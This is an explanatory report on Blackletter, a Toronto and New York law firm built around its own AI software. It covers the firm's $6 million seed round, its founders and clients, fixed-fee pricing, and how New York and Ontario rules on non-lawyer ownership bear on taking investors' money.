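# Blackletter: a $6 million seed round for a law firm built on its own AI software

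## What Blackletter is and what it raised

Blackletter is a law firm based in Toronto and New York City. It handles contracts, fundraising, employment papers and similar work for startups and other growing companies, and it quotes a price before it starts. Its lawyers use BlackletterOS, the firm's own software, which applies AI to legal tasks and keeps a record of each client's past matters. Jonathan Rosenbluth and David Stewart, two former leaders at the AI company Cohere, founded the firm in 2026 with Avi Brudner, a former chief operating officer of the tax-software company Blue J. In November 2026 they announced that the firm had raised $6 million USD in seed funding. Nearly everything public about the firm comes from the firm itself, through an interview, the announcement, a sales listing and some job ads.

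Lawyers call a rule "black-letter law" when it is so settled that nobody disputes it, and other businesses have used the phrase too. CodeX TechIndex's *BlackLetter*, an entry in a Stanford directory of legal technology, describes an encrypted messaging product for lawyers and their clients that started in Chicago in 2012. That product is unrelated to the Toronto firm.

### The round

Riehl's *Why an ex-Cohere leader doesn't want you to call ...* (2026), written for the Canadian technology news site BetaKit, gives the fullest account of the funding. Lerer Hippeau, a New York venture capital firm, led the $6 million USD round (about $8.5 million CAD). The venture firms Seven Stars, Maple VC, Garage Capital and Ripple Ventures also invested. The individual investors were Cohere's co-founders, Aidan Gomez, Ivan Zhang and Nick Frosst; Jae Lee, chief executive of the video-AI company TwelveLabs;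 and Sara Hooker, chief executive of the AI company Adaption. BetaKit's story gives the announcement date as Tuesday, November 10. Two shorter notices, Bipsiq's *Blackletter Raises $6 Million in Seed Funding Led by Lerer Hippeau* (2026) and an entry in The Fashion Law's *Legal Tech Funding + M&A Tracker* (2026), give it as November 9.

Lerer Hippeau routinely makes seed investments. It had invested in more than 350 companies since 2010, and one of its two new funds was for companies at the seed stage or earlier, according to *Lerer Hippeau Announces Two New Funds Totaling $230 Million* (2022), published by Cooley, the large conventional law firm that represented it on those funds. An investor with that many holdings expects a good share of them to fail, so its decision to lead Blackletter's round suggests little more than that professionals with no evident tie to the founders thought the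 plan was worth trying.

Four of the five individual investors come from Cohere, the founders' old employer. One of them, Hooker, founded Cohere's research lab and left in 2025, according to LabIndex, a directory of AI labs. The four probably know Rosenbluth and Stewart better than any outside fund could. But they know them as people who build and sell AI software, which is weak evidence about the quality of a law firm's advice.

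A seed round is a startup's first substantial sale of shares, or of rights to shares. The company gets cash to spend before its revenue can cover its costs, and the investors get a stake in its future value. Blackletter handles such financings for clients, and its job ad *Venture Financing Counsel* lists priced rounds, SAFEs and convertible notes. In a priced round, the company and its investors agree on what the whole company is worth, and the investors receive shares immediately. If they had valued Blackletter at $30 million including the new money, $6 million would have bought 20% of it; at $60 million, it would have bought 10%. A SAFE (simple agreement for future equity) lets them agree on a valuation later. The investor pays now and receives shares at the next priced round, usually at a discount or under a maximum valuation. A convertible note works similarly, but it is a loan until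 it converts into shares.

The reports do not give the method Blackletter used for itself. They also leave out its valuation, its revenue, the terms for the shares and how much each investor paid. The $6 million therefore shows how much cash the firm has but very little about how highly the investors rate it, since the founders might have given up a tenth of the company or a third. Leaving these details out is normal at the seed stage. The Fashion Law gives valuations for Harvey ($15.5 billion) and Legora ($8.8 billion), the two big sellers of AI software to lawyers, but none for the seed rounds it lists in November. The reports also don't identify which legal entity took the money, a less routine omission because New York bars non-lawyers from owning law firms.

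The round is mid-sized compared with those of similar businesses. According to the same tracker, in the same month the British consumer-law firm Alecto raised $20 million in seed funding, the real-estate legal service Athena raised $2.5 million in pre-seed funding, and the Swedish subscription service Lawster raised about $709,000.

Blackletter plans to spend the money on lawyers and engineers, so how long the money lasts depends mostly on how many people the firm employs. Built In Chicago's *Blackletter*, an undated company profile, lists a staff of 11. If each person cost $200,000 a year in pay and overheads (a guess, since the firm's ads give no salary figures), 11 people would use up $6 million in about two years and nine months with no income. Doubling the staff would halve that time, while client fees would extend it.

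### The founders, and who is a lawyer

Rosenbluth, the chief executive, trained in law but then worked mostly outside it. The Org's *Jonathan Rosenbluth*, a staff directory entry, lists a Harvard law degree, a summer associate position (a student job) at the large New York law firm Skadden, and consulting at McKinsey. He was at Cohere from April 2021 to August 2025. Vector Institute's *Jonathan Rosenbluth*, a speaker biography from those years, credits him with starting Cohere's sales, partnerships, solution architecture and business operations teams before he moved to product strategy. The Org also lists him as a co-founder, from July 2025, of Oumi, a company that the coverage of Blackletter doesn't mention.

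Cohere sells AI to businesses and governments. Its main products are language models, which are trained on text and can read, draft and revise documents. CDA Institute's *Ivan Zhang* (2026), a biography of one of Cohere's co-founders, calls the company a "security-first enterprise AI company", meaning that it seeks customers who worry about where their data goes, as law firms and their clients do.

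Stewart's background is technical. According to The Org's *David Stewart*, he earned a degree in information technology at Virginia Tech, worked as a data scientist at the accounting firm PwC and the AI company Primer, and joined Cohere in 2022, where he became director of solution architecture. That job is to work out with a customer how a language model would fit into its business and then design the system, which is close to what he would need to do for Blackletter's lawyers.

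Brudner has experience selling AI to a cautious profession. Zonebourse's *Avi Brudner*, a page on a French-language financial site, lists him as Blue J's chief operating officer and names some of the company's early products, including a tool for deciding whether a worker counts as an employee. According to the University of Toronto's *Startup Job Board*, Blue J now uses generative AI for tax research. On November 10, the day of BetaKit's story on Blackletter, Brudner's old company raised US$176 million, far more than Blackletter's $6 million, at a valuation above US$700 million.

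It is unclear whether any of the three may practise law. The press reports, biographies and job ads don't identify any of them as a licensed lawyer. Rosenbluth has a Harvard degree, but law graduates in New York must also pass the bar exam and a character review before a court will admit them, and Ontario has its own licensing body, the Law Society. The profiles of Stewart and Brudner mention no legal training. The three can still run a business that employs lawyers, but the legal judgment may have to come from people the firm has hired.

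Those people are anonymous so far. The job ads mention "leading law firms" in the founding team's past but name no one, and the contacts in the firm's sales listing are Rosenbluth and a head of sales. *Employment Counsel (US)* requires a licence in a US jurisdiction. *Commercial Counsel (Canada)* lists four to ten years at a leading firm or in a company's legal department, which in practice implies a licence, though the ad does not state this. A prospective client can ask for a name and look it up, since New York and Ontario both keep public registers of lawyers.

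Rosenbluth told Riehl that the idea came from his experience as a client. At Cohere it was "abundantly clear" to him that AI should be improving legal services, but he did not feel any improvement in the services he received. He says lawyers at other firms are "disincentivized" from making full use of such tools, so he would rather build them for lawyers he employs than sell them to other firms.

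### What it offers

The firm operated without publicity until June 2026. BetaKit lists its services as corporate, commercial, financing, merger and acquisition, and employment law. Blackletter gives more detail in a sales listing with Visible Hands, a startup network whose members get 10% off. According to the listing, commercial work covers confidentiality agreements, software subscriptions, supplier contracts and the data-processing terms that go with them. Corporate work covers setting up the company, board approvals and stock option grants. Employment work includes offer letters, separations and staff handbooks, and financing work ranges from a startup's first SAFE to its late rounds.

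Most of this is work that every startup needs and that varies little between startups, so it is a sensible place to begin with software. Mergers are the exception, and they appear in the November press reports but not in the sales listing or the job ads, so the firm may have added them recently or may handle them only occasionally. Courtroom litigation does not appear in any of these sources.

The firm has advertised at least four posts for lawyers, including *Commercial Counsel (US)*, and describes itself in the ads as "a small team making our earliest hires". The Canadian post involves three days a week in the Toronto office, and the American ones are remote. If the 11 staff include the head of sales and the three founders, and those four do not practise law, at most seven people do the legal work and write the software.

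### The client figures

About 75 companies and investors had probably signed up for something by early November, or roughly 15 a month. Riehl reports in BetaKit that Rosenbluth said the firm has "courted 75 clients" since June, which could strictly mean that it had only pursued them. But the article then names "some of its clients", and Bipsiq, whose wording seems to follow the announcement, says the firm "secured more than 75".

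Both versions come from the firm, though, and "client" can be defined loosely. A startup that sent in one confidentiality agreement in July and never came back could count the same as a company that has handed over all its contracts. The share of clients who return, or the revenue from the ten largest, would be far more informative than the total. Bipsiq also includes investors among the clients, and it is unclear whether any of Blackletter's own backers are counted.

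Both reports name the same three clients. TwelveLabs is the weakest evidence that Blackletter does good work, because its chief executive invested his own money in the firm. That gives him a reason to send it work and lend it his company's name regardless of quality. He may have invested because he liked the work, but neither report gives the dates that would show whether TwelveLabs was a client first.

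Fanatics, the American sports merchandise and betting group, is a more significant client because it has no announced stake in the firm and could afford any lawyers it liked. Bipsiq identifies the client specifically as Fanatics Betting & Gaming, the group's gambling arm. The work Blackletter does for it is not public, and large companies often give a new supplier a small, low-risk job first.

Ada, a Toronto company that makes AI customer-service software, is a Blackletter client, but it is not known what work the firm does for it. Ada recently agreed to merge with the American communications company Dialpad in a deal worth $600 million CAD. Work on a merger of that size would be strong evidence that clients trust Blackletter with more than routine contracts. Rosenbluth did not comment on whether the firm worked on the deal. Lawyers owe their clients confidentiality and normally decline such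 questions whatever the answer, so his silence is not evidence either way.

### The billable hour and the "AI-native" label

BetaKit presents Blackletter as a challenge to the billable hour, the practice of charging clients for each hour a lawyer works. Lawyers at most business firms record their time, often in six-minute units, and the firm multiplies the total by each lawyer's rate. A contract that takes five hours at $800 an hour costs the client $4,000. If the firm buys software that cuts the job to two hours, the bill falls to $1,600, and the firm loses 60% of the revenue unless it can raise its rate or fill the three free hours with other paid work. This is the disincentive Rosenbluth has in mind. SignalFire's *Beyond the billable hour*, an investor's essay based partly on talks with lawyers, describes how hourly billing also affects the way firms staff their work and measure productivity,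 and the lawyers in it expected the practice to be hard to undo.

Under a fixed fee, the firm benefits from the three hours saved, so Blackletter has a reason to use its software as much as it safely can. But a firm can use AI and still bill by the hour. GeekWire profiled Talairis, a two-lawyer firm that has built its own AI agents and charges about half the usual hourly rate of a lawyer at a large firm.

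Rosenbluth does not want Blackletter called an "AI-native law firm", the usual term for a firm designed around AI from the start. He says the phrase "connotes cheap and fast", while he is hiring great lawyers. He told Riehl that nobody would call a firm that uses Microsoft Word "a Microsoft-native law firm".

He is right about the connotation. Y Combinator's *General Legal*, a launch notice for a firm that embraces the label, leads with a one-hour turnaround and a price of $500 per deal. In *Lessons learned from an AI-first law firm and the future of legal practice*, Runyon (2026) writes for Thomson Reuters, which sells software to law firms, that AI-native firms can dramatically lower the cost of legal services. She adds that their lawyers are becoming more "technician" and less trusted adviser. A firm trying to recruit experienced lawyers, and to win clients who can pay for them, has good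 reason to avoid that description. Other writers use the term more loosely. The Fashion Law's tracker applies it to Norm Law, a firm that "combines AI with attorney oversight", a definition Blackletter easily meets. But the tracker describes Blackletter as "technology-enabled", the same phrase used in Blackletter's Built In Chicago profile.

The comparison with Word is weaker. Every firm can buy the same copy of Word, and Word does not get better at a firm's contracts as its lawyers use it. Blackletter employs engineers to write software that no other firm has, and it is raising money to hire more of them. It tells applicants that their expertise "educates our platform". Its lawyers are expected to notice what keeps coming up in negotiations and turn it into templates and playbooks, which set out the contract terms a client accepts, rejects or offers instead. The firm also advertises itself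 as fast and cheap, promising in the Visible Hands listing to review documents in under 24 hours at prices "often under half the cost of legacy firms".

Even without the "AI-native" label, Blackletter differs from an established firm that buys AI tools, because it writes its own and does not lose fees when they save time. It is much harder to distinguish from firms that do use the label. LawFuel's *Inside Moritz* reports that one of these, Moritz, takes requests by email, Slack or its own platform, quotes a fixed fee up front, returns work within hours or the same day, and recruits senior lawyers from well-known firms. Blackletter's listing describes nearly the same service, including the use of Slack. The difference Rosenbluth is pointing to would have to be in how much of the work the lawyers do themselves. Moritz says its AI does roughly 80% and senior lawyers do the rest, including all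 the advice. Blackletter's listing describes an experienced lawyer leading each job with the AI in support, but gives no figure.

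## Taking investors' money when only lawyers may own the firm

Investors in a seed round normally expect shares, but New York and Ontario, where Blackletter has its offices, do not let venture funds own shares in a law firm. They also forbid law firms from paying outsiders a percentage of their fees. A business like Blackletter therefore needs another way for investors to profit from legal work.

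### Rule 5.4 in New York

New York's restrictions are in Rule 5.4 of its Rules of Professional Conduct, and a lawyer who breaks them risks professional discipline. Rule 5.4(a) forbids lawyers and law firms to share legal fees with a non-lawyer, with narrow exceptions. Rule 5.4(b) forbids a partnership between a lawyer and a non-lawyer if any of its business is the practice of law. Rule 5.4(d), the biggest obstacle to a seed round, bars a lawyer from practising in a for-profit firm if a non-lawyer owns any interest in it, is a director or officer of it, or has the right to direct a lawyer's professional judgment.

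Even a 1% stake breaks the rule, and a fund's promise not to interfere with the lawyers doesn't change that. The only exception to the ownership ban in the text that appears in the New York State Bar Association's *Opinion 1291* (2026) is for a lawyer's estate, whose representative may hold the lawyer's shares for a reasonable time.

If none of Blackletter's three founders is a licensed lawyer, they cannot own any part of a New York law firm or be its chief executive or chief operating officer. They could hold those titles in a separate company that supplies the firm.

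The rule is meant to keep people who do not owe the client a lawyer's duties from influencing the advice. Suppose a startup asks its lawyer whether it needs a long, custom shareholder agreement when a short standard one would do. The lawyer must recommend the standard one, even though it brings in less money. An investor who receives part of every fee has no such duty and would prefer the longer agreement.

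The same worry lies behind the ban on sharing fees. Imagine a law firm that relies on a software company owned by investors. The firm collects $1,000,000 in fees in its first year, and it could pay the software company either a flat $400,000 or 40% of its fees. The two arrangements cost the same until the fees change:

| Fees collected | Flat payment | Left for the law firm | 40% payment | Left for the law firm |
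|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | $400,000 | $600,000 | $400,000 | $600,000 |
| $1,500,000 | $400,000 | $1,100,000 | $600,000 | $900,000 |
| $600,000 | $400,000 | $200,000 | $240,000 | $360,000 |

Under the percentage arrangement, the software company gets 40 cents of every extra dollar that clients pay, whether the lawyers earned it by serving more clients well or by selling a client unnecessary work. Under the flat arrangement, the company gets none of the extra money.

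A New York law firm may not make the percentage arrangement with a non-lawyer. The New York State Bar Association's ethics committee considered a very similar plan in *Ethics Opinion 1289* (2025). A lawyer wanted to set up a lawyer-owned business that would submit companies' annual tax filings, and to pay the developer of its technology a percentage of the revenue. The committee concluded that this would violate Rule 5.4(a) if the business operated as a law firm. The arrangement would still violate the rule if the percentage were limited to the fees from certain matters, or based on the firm's profits instead of its revenue. The committee reasoned that a non-lawyer who earns money this way has an incentive to push the firm towards higher fees by improper means.

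The committee did allow the business to share revenue with the developer if it provided only non-legal services and its customers could not reasonably think otherwise. At a minimum, the business would have to warn them in writing that they did not have the protection of a client-lawyer relationship. This exception does not help Blackletter, which sells itself as a law firm. The committee's opinions do not bind a court, but a New York lawyer who ignored this one would be taking an obvious risk.

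If fees fall to $600,000, the flat payment takes two thirds of them and leaves $200,000 for the lawyers' pay and everything else. A new firm with unpredictable income could soon owe its supplier more than it can pay, and that debt may give the supplier influence over the firm even if the contract doesn't.

### Ontario's rules

Ontario restricts who may own a law firm by licensing firms. Under the Government of Ontario's *Law Society Act* (1990), a corporation needs a certificate of authorization to practise law. Every shareholder of a lawyers' corporation must be a lawyer licensed in Ontario, according to eCampusOntario's *Chapter 3*, part of an online textbook on law practice. The law societies that regulate lawyers in each Canadian province also prohibit sharing fees with non-lawyers.

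The main exception is the multi-discipline practice. An Ontario lawyer may form a partnership with someone whose profession, trade or occupation "supports or supplements" the practice of law. The Law Society's examples include accountants, tax consultants and trademark agents, all of whom would do work for the firm's clients. A venture fund contributes only money, so it does not seem to qualify. An engineer who builds the firm's software might have a better argument, though software engineers are not among the examples.

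The conditions for these partnerships are in Part III of the Law Society's By-Law 7. According to guidance from the Law Society of Upper Canada (now the Law Society of Ontario), the same conditions apply when an Ontario lawyer goes into partnership with a foreign legal consultant, a lawyer from abroad with a permit to advise in Ontario on foreign law. So even a fully licensed New York lawyer who moved to a Toronto office under such a permit would have to meet extra conditions before becoming a partner there.

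The Law Society's rules also allow an "affiliation", in which lawyers regularly work with an outside business to deliver or promote the lawyers' legal services and the business's non-legal ones. The big accounting networks have come to offer legal services in Canada this way. KPMG Law has more than 175 lawyers in the country, according to *Should Canada Allow Non-Lawyer Ownership of Law Firms?*, a commentary by Eshqoor, an Ontario lawyer who favours changing the rules. Lawyers own these firms on paper, but Eshqoor points out that the accounting business supplies the brand, the offices, the technology and many of the clients. He calls the ownership rule "a fiction" in such cases.

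Two smaller exceptions are less useful to an ordinary startup. The first lets registered charities and non-profits employ lawyers to serve the public. The second is a Law Society pilot project for approved providers of innovative legal technology, whose owners need not be lawyers (Murad, 2024, *Embracing innovation*).

The Law Society considered going much further. In 2012 it formed a working group on alternative business structures (ABS), law firms that non-lawyers may own in whole or part. Canadian Lawyer's *Is non-lawyer ownership on its way?* describes the four models the group proposed in February 2014. Two capped outside ownership at 49% and two had no cap. Within each pair, one model limited the firm to legal services and the other let it sell most other services too. The group was optimistic at this stage, and argued that the existing restrictions could not be justified without evidence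 that loosening them would cause harm.

The benchers, who govern the Law Society, voted unanimously to consult the profession. Some had doubts from the start. Law Times reported that one of them, Gerald Swaye, objected to non-lawyers owning firms in any capacity. Many supporters of the idea then lost their seats in a Law Society election, while several open opponents won. In September 2015 the working group recommended against further study of majority or controlling ownership by outsiders.

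Accounts of that decision conflict. Legal Matters Canada, in an article about a Toronto injury lawyer who opposed the change, reports that the Law Society rejected minority ownership in 2015. But Law Times' *ABS report*, written that month, quotes the working group as ruling out only majority or controlling stakes in traditional firms and recommending further study of "more limited" outside ownership. Law Times is more reliable here because it quotes the document. The discrepancy made little practical difference, since Murad was still campaigning in 2024 against a rule that lawyers must own 100% of an Ontario firm.

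The group mostly cited a lack of evidence. According to Legal Futures' *Report on ABS benefits says England and Wales experience "inconclusive"*, the group found no transformative improvement in access to justice in England or Australia, where outsiders could already own firms. Firms with outside owners seemed to innovate more, but most were existing practices making modest changes. The group also worried about the cost of regulation and about conflicts of interest, since English insurers had invested in firms that represent injured people. All of this predates language models, so it is weak evidence on whether outside money helps a law firm build AI software.

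### A lawyer-owned firm with an investor-owned supplier

The structure that fits the existing rules best involves two companies. Lawyers own the law firm. Investors, founders and anyone else can own a management services organization (MSO), which supplies the firm with almost everything except legal advice. DLA Piper's *Managed Services Organizations vs. Alternative Business Structures* (2026), a guide by a large law firm, explains how this works:

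1. The law firm alone practises law. It takes on the clients, makes all the professional decisions and receives all the legal fees.
2. The MSO develops the technology and handles marketing, office space, human resources and accounting. It also owns the software and the firm's trade name, and licenses both to the firm.
3. The law firm pays the MSO a reasonable market price for these services, which must not depend on the firm's fees, revenue or profits.
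4. The MSO's owners share whatever profit it makes. Their contract with the law firm may not give them control over legal judgment, the choice of clients, strategy or settlements.

The lawyers who advise clients have to work for the law firm, while the MSO can employ the engineers and administrators. The Illinois state bar concluded in 1997 that an MSO would be practising law without authorization if it provided legal services through in-house lawyers.

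For a firm built around its own software, this arrangement puts most of what investors want into the company they are allowed to own. But it can limit their return. If the law firm's fees grow by half and the MSO still receives $400,000, the investors gain nothing from that growth.

A "cost-plus" fee partly solves this. Suppose the MSO spends $320,000 a year supporting the law firm and adds 25%, for a fee of $400,000. If the firm takes on more clients and the cost of supporting it rises to $400,000, the fee rises to $500,000 and the MSO's profit goes from $80,000 to $100,000. The investors therefore benefit from the firm's growth when it means more work for the MSO, but not when the lawyers simply charge more. An MSO can also supply several law firms, so a business in both New York and Ontario could use one MSO and two firms, each owned by locally licensed lawyers.

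The parties could also abuse a flat fee. If they reset it every January to 40% of the previous year's revenue, it would be a percentage fee with a delay, and a regulator would have good reason to treat it as one.

Texas has the most direct official guidance. In February 2025 the state bar's ethics committee issued Opinion 706, which lawyers at Holland & Knight explain in an article on Mondaq. A company owned by non-lawyers planned to sell law firms technology and support services for a fee based on the firms' revenue. The committee held that this would be illegal fee-sharing, however useful the services were. It also held that a lawyer may own shares in such a company alongside non-lawyers, as long as the company does not practise law. A lawyer who invests in the company and refers clients to it, or uses its services in representing them, may have to disclose the investment and get the clients'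 written consent.

The Holland & Knight lawyers read the opinion as implicit approval of MSOs. They work on such deals and have an interest in that reading, but it seems fair for the facts in the Texas question, where the company offered its platform to lawyers and law firms generally. A supplier built for a single firm, with the same brand and founders, would raise harder questions about whether the lawyers could say no to it. Opinion 706 is also only persuasive authority outside Texas.

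In January 2026, DLA Piper said that the MSO model "can work anywhere" in the United States, since the law firm remains an ordinary lawyer-owned firm. By November, Hausberg (2026) was complaining in *Weil Gotshal is a canary in the legal coal mine* of a "growing patchwork of conflicting state rules" about MSOs. He invests in MSOs, so he presumably would have preferred to report that the model was safe everywhere. New York's Opinion 1289 supports the basic idea that a law firm may pay a technology supplier an amount that isn't tied to the firm's fees, but the committee was not asked about an MSO and did not approve one.

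The question is even less settled in Canada. Many large Canadian firms keep their staff, leases and technology in a separate company, but the lawyers usually own that company too, and outside investors are newer. *Management services and the evolution of private investment in Canadian law firms*, a June 2026 analysis by the law firm MLT Aikins, gives the example of Litco LSO, which provides back-office services to law firms and sold a minority stake to the Canadian Business Growth Fund in 2025.

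MLT Aikins expects regulators to ask whether an arrangement amounts to fee-sharing, and whether the investors' returns follow legal fees or the firm's profits too closely. Regulators would also ask whether investors can influence the legal work, the choice of clients, staffing or decisions about conflicts of interest, and whether client information stays confidential and privileged (protected from disclosure in court). The underlying question is whether the lawyers are genuinely independent.

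Confidentiality would be a practical problem for any firm whose software keeps a record of each client's past matters, as BlackletterOS does. If an investor-owned company ran that software, its engineers might be able to see contracts the client had shown only to its lawyers. The firm and the company would need to limit that access in both their contract and the software. Staffing is also sensitive, because a supplier that handles recruitment and payroll could affect which lawyers the firm hires, even if it never comments on a case.

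### A firm that investors may own

In an alternative business structure, there is only one company, the law firm, and investors buy shares in it. The firm employs the lawyers and engineers, owns the software, collects the fees and pays its owners a share of the profit. Investors can have a say in the budget or which markets to enter, but they may not interfere with a lawyer's professional judgment in a client's case. This is simpler than an MSO and suits a venture fund much better, because the fund owns part of the business that clients pay.

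Few places in North America let outside investors own part of a law firm. Arizona is the most permissive. It abolished its ban in 2020, and Eshqoor says the state has since licensed well over 100 such firms, and that each must have a compliance lawyer. Puerto Rico caps outside ownership at 49% and forbids investors to provide anything but money. Utah approves only firms whose outside investment will substantially help consumers who lack legal services, which a firm that drafts software contracts would find hard to show. Washington, D.C. lets an individual non-lawyer own part of a firm if their professional work helps the firm serve its clients. That could suit a founder who designs the software, but it excludes anyone who only invests.

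The Legal Services Act 2007 allows law firms in England and Wales to have outside owners. People who hold certain interests in a firm need approval from a licensing authority. According to the Legal Services Board's *Section 13*, the aim is to detect anyone with "improper significant influence".

An Arizona licence would not allow a firm with a New York office to have non-lawyer owners. The American Bar Association, whose model rules most states follow, concluded in 1991 that a firm with non-lawyer owners cannot open a branch in a state that prohibits such ownership. New York's Rule 5.4(d) leads to the same result for lawyers who practise there.

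New York lawyers can still do business with such a firm, and *Opinion 1291* explains the limits. The question came from a New York tax lawyer who was thinking about retirement. He wanted two family trusts to own a new Arizona law firm, managed by his son, and he wanted his New York firm to work with it and receive part of its fees.

The committee found that a New York lawyer may hold a financial interest in this kind of firm where such firms are legal. The son, who was also licensed in New York, could manage the firm. But he could not use it to provide legal services whose main effect was clearly in New York, because New York's ban would then apply to him.

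The committee considered the fees under Rule 5.4(a)(4), an exception New York had just adopted. Since November 10, 2025, it has allowed a lawyer to divide a fee with another lawyer or law firm that has non-lawyer owners. The other firm's home jurisdiction must allow such owners, and the New York lawyer must not let any non-lawyer interfere with the advice or the client relationship. The division must also comply with Rule 1.5(g), which covers fee splits between lawyers in different firms. Each firm's share must match the work it does, unless both firms accept joint responsibility in writing. The client must know the shares and agree to them, with written confirmation, and the total fee must not be excessive.

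For example, an investor-owned Arizona firm and a lawyer-owned New York firm might work together on a financing for a $10,000 fee. If the New York lawyers did 70% of the work and the client agreed to the split, they could take $7,000 and the Arizona firm $3,000. The investors would profit from the Arizona firm's share without owning any of the New York firm.

The exception does not cover the 40% arrangement, because it applies to fees that lawyers divide with other lawyers or law firms, and a software company is neither. Other states may also be stricter than New York. California has passed a law, AB 931, that largely prevents its lawyers from sharing fees with out-of-state firms of this kind.

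### Changing the law

If New York or Ontario allowed outside ownership, a local firm could sell shares to a fund. The firm would employ its own lawyers, keep its fees and pay dividends, and the regulator would decide which matters the owners had to stay out of. Quebec lets non-lawyers own part of a law practice organized as a professional corporation, if lawyers or other regulated professionals hold at least half of the voting shares. Washington State's highest court has approved a pilot program on non-lawyer ownership.

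The 49% cap that Ontario considered would be enough for most seed investors, such as a fund that buys 10% or 20% of a startup. But it could be a serious problem for founders who are not lawyers, because their shares would count toward the same cap. If a fund held 20%, these founders could keep at most 29% between them, and lawyers would have to own the other 51%, even if they had not started the company.

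MLT Aikins sees little sign that Canadian law societies are ready to allow broad private equity ownership. Ontario has been discussing such a reform since 2012, so a startup with a few years of cash cannot count on it.

### The case for outside capital and the case against

The argument for outside capital most relevant to Blackletter is about the cost of technology. A partnership has to pay for software out of its partners' earnings or with loans, and partners close to retirement have little reason to give up income for a system that will pay off in ten years. Eshqoor relies on the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who argues that the ownership ban keeps law firms small and labour-intensive. In his summary, a firm that can't sell shares can't build the systems that would cut the price of a service from $2,000 to $400. Those prices are only illustrative.

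Blackletter's round slightly weakens Eshqoor's case for reform, since the firm raised $6 million with the bans on non-lawyer ownership in place. Eshqoor would reply that venture-backed startups can pay for elaborate structures but small neighbourhood firms cannot. He runs a small fixed-fee practice, so the reform would help firms like his.

Supporters also argue that shares give lawyers a reason to stay. Weil, Gotshal & Manges, a large New York firm, collapsed in late October 2026. *Rise of AI "slowing down" investors' interest in law firms* (Rose, 2026) reports that Will Evans of the investment bank Guggenheim Securities believes the firm would probably have survived if its senior partners had owned valuable shares that they would lose by leaving. Nobody can test that, and Evans advises on such investments for a living. He also said that investors will be put off if the benefits of AI go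 more to clients than to the law firm. That could be a problem for Blackletter, which is promising clients a large part of the benefit through its low advertised prices.

Opponents think profit-seeking owners will change which clients a firm accepts and how hard it works for them. John McLeish, the Toronto injury lawyer in the Legal Matters Canada article, says a firm run strictly for profit would turn away a deserving client with a risky case. He mentions Slater and Gordon, an Australian firm that was the first law firm in the world to list on a stock exchange. Its share price collapsed after a bad acquisition, and an American hedge fund replaced its managers. This shows that outside ownership can destabilize a firm, although Weil collapsed without outside owners. It isn't evidence that clients received worse advice.

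Murad responds to the worry about profit by arguing that a firm that can't stay profitable doesn't serve its clients well either. He would keep non-lawyers away from clients' legal questions and charge firms extra for the cost of supervising them. Hausberg argues that an MSO already separates the business from the legal practice, and that a lawyer's duty to a client doesn't disappear when the firm's source of capital changes.

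Eshqoor goes further and argues that lawyers in accounting-firm affiliates have faced commercial pressure for decades without a disciplinary record of corrupted advice. That is only modest evidence, since a client who received slightly worse advice because of a business relationship might never find out, and so would never complain. Accountants, unlike venture funds, also have professional duties.

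Much of this debate is about ordinary people with injury claims. Hausberg's firm has invested only in personal injury law so far, and McLeish practises it. Blackletter's clients are companies, which are better able to protect themselves than someone who needs a lawyer once after a car crash. Many have managers who read contracts every week and can change lawyers if the service gets worse.

Blackletter does have a conflict to manage that an injury firm would not, because venture funds backed it and it represents startups that sell shares to venture funds. Suppose a client is negotiating with one of Blackletter's investors over how much control the investor will get. The client needs a lawyer who will push back, but that lawyer may depend on the investor's money for software, salary or both. Under New York's Rule 1.7, lawyers whose financial interests create a significant risk to their judgment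 may continue only if they reasonably believe they can still represent the client well and the client gives informed consent, confirmed in writing. The conflict comes from the investors' business, so it exists however the firm is structured and whatever shares the investors hold.

### What Blackletter has disclosed

Blackletter has not made its structure public. In BetaKit, Riehl calls it both a law firm and a startup, and describes the plan as building a law firm "on top of" the company's AI platform. That wording could fit either an MSO or a single company, and journalists do not choose such phrases with Rule 5.4 in mind. The story does not name the law firm's owners or mention an MSO or an Arizona licence. There is no evidence that Blackletter has broken any rule, but outsiders cannot tell how it complies without knowing which legal entity took the investors' money.

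A client's engagement letter should name the firm giving the advice. The client can then ask who owns that firm, whether a separate company runs BlackletterOS, how the firm pays for it, and who outside the firm can read the client's documents.

Blackletter's ad for commercial counsel in Toronto offers "competitive salary plus equity", without naming the company that would issue the equity. If the law firm issues it, only licensed lawyers could hold the shares, and a lawyer who left could sell them only to other lawyers. Murad notes that the ownership rule makes law firms worth much less than comparable businesses, partly because there are few possible buyers.

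Shares in a separate software company would be closer to what employees of other startups receive. Anyone could buy them, and they would rise in value if the software did well. The Texas opinion supports letting lawyers own such shares, but suggests that a lawyer who uses the company's product in a client's case may have to disclose the investment. Lawyers at a firm like Blackletter would use the product in nearly every case, so they might have to disclose their investment to nearly every client.

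## Handling a client's request from start to finish

Blackletter describes a three-step process for handling requests in its Visible Hands listing. The client sends a request by Slack (a workplace messaging app), by email or through the firm's portal, and immediately gets a fixed price. An experienced lawyer then leads the work, supported by the firm's AI system. Within 24 hours, the client receives the finished document and an easy-to-understand summary.

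The firm uses this process for what it calls "everyday matters", the routine commercial, corporate and employment documents described earlier. The listing also includes master services agreements (general terms for a continuing business relationship), order forms, annual approvals, and agreements with employees, contractors and advisers.

### What fits into 24 hours

The 24 hours cover one piece of Blackletter's work, not the whole deal. If the firm returns a marked-up contract on Tuesday, the other side may take two weeks to answer, and that answer may need another review.

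Blackletter can plausibly keep the promise for a single review. Crosby, a New York law firm that uses AI to negotiate commercial contracts, cut its median turnaround to 58 minutes within about a year of launching, according to Upstarts' *This AI Law Firm Helps Startups Like Cursor Sell Faster*. The promise is harder to keep when many contracts arrive at once. A lawyer who needs an hour for each contract will miss the deadline if twelve arrive on the last afternoon of the quarter, when sales teams are rushing to close deals. Blackletter has only a handful of lawyers to share that work.

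The listing separates venture financing from everyday work. A lawyer could prepare a standard SAFE in a day, but not a priced round. Scott Stevenson, the chief executive of Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, told Asplund in an interview that his company signed ten documents to close its $50 million round (*Scott Stevenson, CEO of Spellbook, on building Cursor for contracts*). Those documents have to agree with each other, so if an investor negotiates an extra board seat, the lawyers may have to change several of them and get everyone's approval again.

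Acquisitions take longer still, because the buyer's lawyers also have to read the target company's contracts. In Sequoia Capital's *Deal Velocity, Not Billable Hours*, Crosby's chief executive, Ryan Daniels, makes an off-the-cuff guess that a master services agreement is about 80 times as complex as a confidentiality agreement, and a merger agreement about 1,000 times. Even if a merger agreement were only 100 times as complex, it would be too much for a one-day service.

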